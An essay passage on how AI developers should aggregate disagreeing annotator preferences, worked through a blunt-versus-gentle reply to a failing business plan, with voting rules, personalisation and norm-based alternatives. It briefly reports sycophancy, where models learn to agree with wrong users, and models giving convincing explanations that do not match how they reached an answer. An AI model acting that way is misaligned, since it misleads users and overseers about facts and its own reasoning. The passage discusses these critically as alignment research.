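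The simplest way to personalise replies is to offer a setting or ask a short question, such as whether the user wants a frank or a gentler assessment, so the system doesn't have to guess from age or gender. The survey warns that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Both concerns apply to the business plan, because the original gentle reply plays down that the costs exceed any plausible sales. The system could let users choose the tone while always telling them clearly about this problem.

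Another option is to show several views. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using multi-winner voting rules to choose a small set of responses that represents the voters, then combining those responses into one answer. Choosing the responses with the highest scores can leave out a view. Suppose the candidates are two versions of the blunt reply, with Borda counts of 0.55 each, and the gentle reply, with 0.40. The top two would both be blunt, whereas a representative pair would include one of each.

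For the business plan, such an answer might say that some advisers would stop spending immediately and others would first look for costs to cut. This is helpful if both views are defensible. If the figures show that no cut could save the business, listing them side by side would make the plan look better than it is.

Sometimes one answer has to serve everyone. Suppose a public agency is printing a single leaflet for people with failing business plans and can use blunt, moderate or gentle wording. Each person gets a benefit of 10 from their preferred wording, 5 from the moderate one and 0 from the opposite one. The blunt wording wins under majority comparison and the Borda count. It also has the highest average benefit, at 6 points compared with 5 for moderate and 4 for gentle. Under a rule that protects the worst-off, the moderate wording wins because nobody gets less than 5. If the moderate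 wording were worth 7 to everyone, it would have the highest average as well. The agency therefore needs to know how acceptable people find the compromise, which a vote between the two extremes doesn't measure.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate AI systems for different groups. That could divide people unnecessarily, and a national government may need one system for all its citizens. Separate systems with different goals could also come into conflict. When groups differ over tone, a setting within one system seems enough.

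### When people are torn

If eighty annotators can't choose because one reply is more honest and the other kinder, neither personalisation nor a fairer count of the votes will help much. The developer should first try to write a reply that has both qualities. It might say plainly that the plan would probably use up the person's savings, recognise the work behind the plan, and explain which figures cause the problem. The developer can then ask the same annotators to compare this reply with the original two. If most now have a clear preference, the conflict came from the available replies and the system doesn't need to resolve it.

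Sometimes no reply can satisfy both values, such as when the person asks whether to tell an elderly parent who lent them the money. The system can then explain what the person would gain and lose by telling the parent now or waiting, or ask which value matters more to them. Asking takes the person's time, so it makes sense mainly when the stakes are high and the answer would change the advice. If the eighty had seen a tie instead of a conflict, asking would achieve nothing.

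Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that keeping values separate only postpones the problem. The argument builds on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and honesty have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for a developer to discover. But a system still has to choose one action, so it must weigh the values implicitly, pick arbitrarily, or hand the decision to a person. Even a reply that lays out a trade-off has to choose which side to mention first.

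With the business plan, leaving the decision to the person asking is a good answer because the savings are theirs. Spizzirri objects that people can't judge every case an AI system meets. That objection is much stronger for an AI agent that makes thousands of decisions a day without supervision than for a chatbot advising one person.

### When one number is enough

In each of the three populations, more people prefer the blunt reply than the gentle one. The counts are 60 against 40 in a split population, and 20 against none under internal conflict. If the system must choose between these two replies, knows nothing about the user and counts everyone equally, it should give the blunt one every time. In that case, repeats, extra buttons and criterion scores would cost money without changing the choice.

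This is correct for that narrow task, as long as undecided annotators don't favour the blunt reply when forced to choose. Many tasks are like this. For example, a company choosing which of two finished versions of a chatbot to release may just want to know which one more people prefer. Pooling also makes sense when there is a right answer. Ge and colleagues point out that standard training suits people making noisy estimates of the same truth. If annotators disagree about which reply adds up the costs correctly, the developer should average out their mistakes or, better, check the sum.

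The objection is weaker for the replies themselves, because a language model can always write another one. Developers can also give users a choice or have the system ask a question, but the 0.6 doesn't show which of these would help. For the business plan, extra labels may well be unnecessary, because a good writer could find a frank but tactful reply that suits nearly everyone. The labels are more useful where no such reply exists, as with the Malaysian question about ethnic privileges, or where the developer can't tell whether a compromise would please both sides or neither.

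### Preferences that should not count

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to letting votes decide such questions at all. They argue that AI systems should aim for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law, whatever annotators prefer. They point to sycophancy, in which models learn to agree with users who are wrong because people reward agreement more reliably than correction. People often vote for the answer that feels good, even though they say they want honesty.

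Kazeev and Phan, who use business plans as one of their examples, would judge advice on a plan by whether the business turns out to be viable, not by how satisfied the raters are. On this view, forty votes for the gentle reply don't justify playing down a fatal problem with the costs. They may still justify a gentler tone, since Kazeev and Phan allow language, style and legitimate trade-offs between values to vary. The two also rule out lying for someone's own good. A system would break this rule by exaggerating the danger to make sure someone gave up a doomed plan, just as it would by flattering them.

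The argument about false reassurance is strong, but it settles only part of the question. A blunt reply and a tactful one can be equally accurate and honest, so the fixed standards give no reason to prefer either. Applying the standards also takes judgment. Kazeev and Phan accept that an AI system may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and that it may have to leave out information when the law requires it. They also concede that how strictly developers can enforce honesty depends partly on what users will tolerate.

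Spizzirri's broader criticism applies to any standard that developers write down and then stop revising, including the lists of principles that some companies train their models to follow. An instruction to be helpful and harmless names two goals that can conflict but doesn't resolve the conflict. Meanings also change as AI spreads. "Transparency" once meant giving a clear explanation, but a model can now give a clear and convincing explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. This is a reason to keep revising the standards, but not to decide the facts about a business plan by vote. Records of where annotators disagree could show which standards need attention.

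### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal, but they don't want developers to impose the standards. They propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. Different systems could then follow different norms. They argue that preferences are a poor basis because people construct them from reasons and values, change them over time, and may hold values that no single scale can represent.

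For the business plan, the developer would ask annotators what an assistant owes someone who is about to lose their savings, rather than which reply they prefer. Even if the sixty and the forty vote differently on every pair of replies, they might agree that the assistant must disclose a serious financial risk and should then respect the person's wishes about tone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise current practice for confusing judgments about a particular norm with people's overall preferences. Separate scores for honesty and kindness would help to avoid this.

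Negotiation is too slow to use for every prompt. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) therefore suggests that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach, using methods that take less time and effort. The approximation could be wrong, and checking it would require evidence of what people actually accept. Kazeev and Phan worry instead that a fair procedure may endorse harmful values if the participants hold them.

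The talks may also fail. Sixty people might insist that an assistant must always state the worst outcome first, while forty insist that it must never do so unless asked. Someone would still have to choose a rule for deciding between them, because a 60–40 vote on the norm would be as ambiguous as the vote on the replies.
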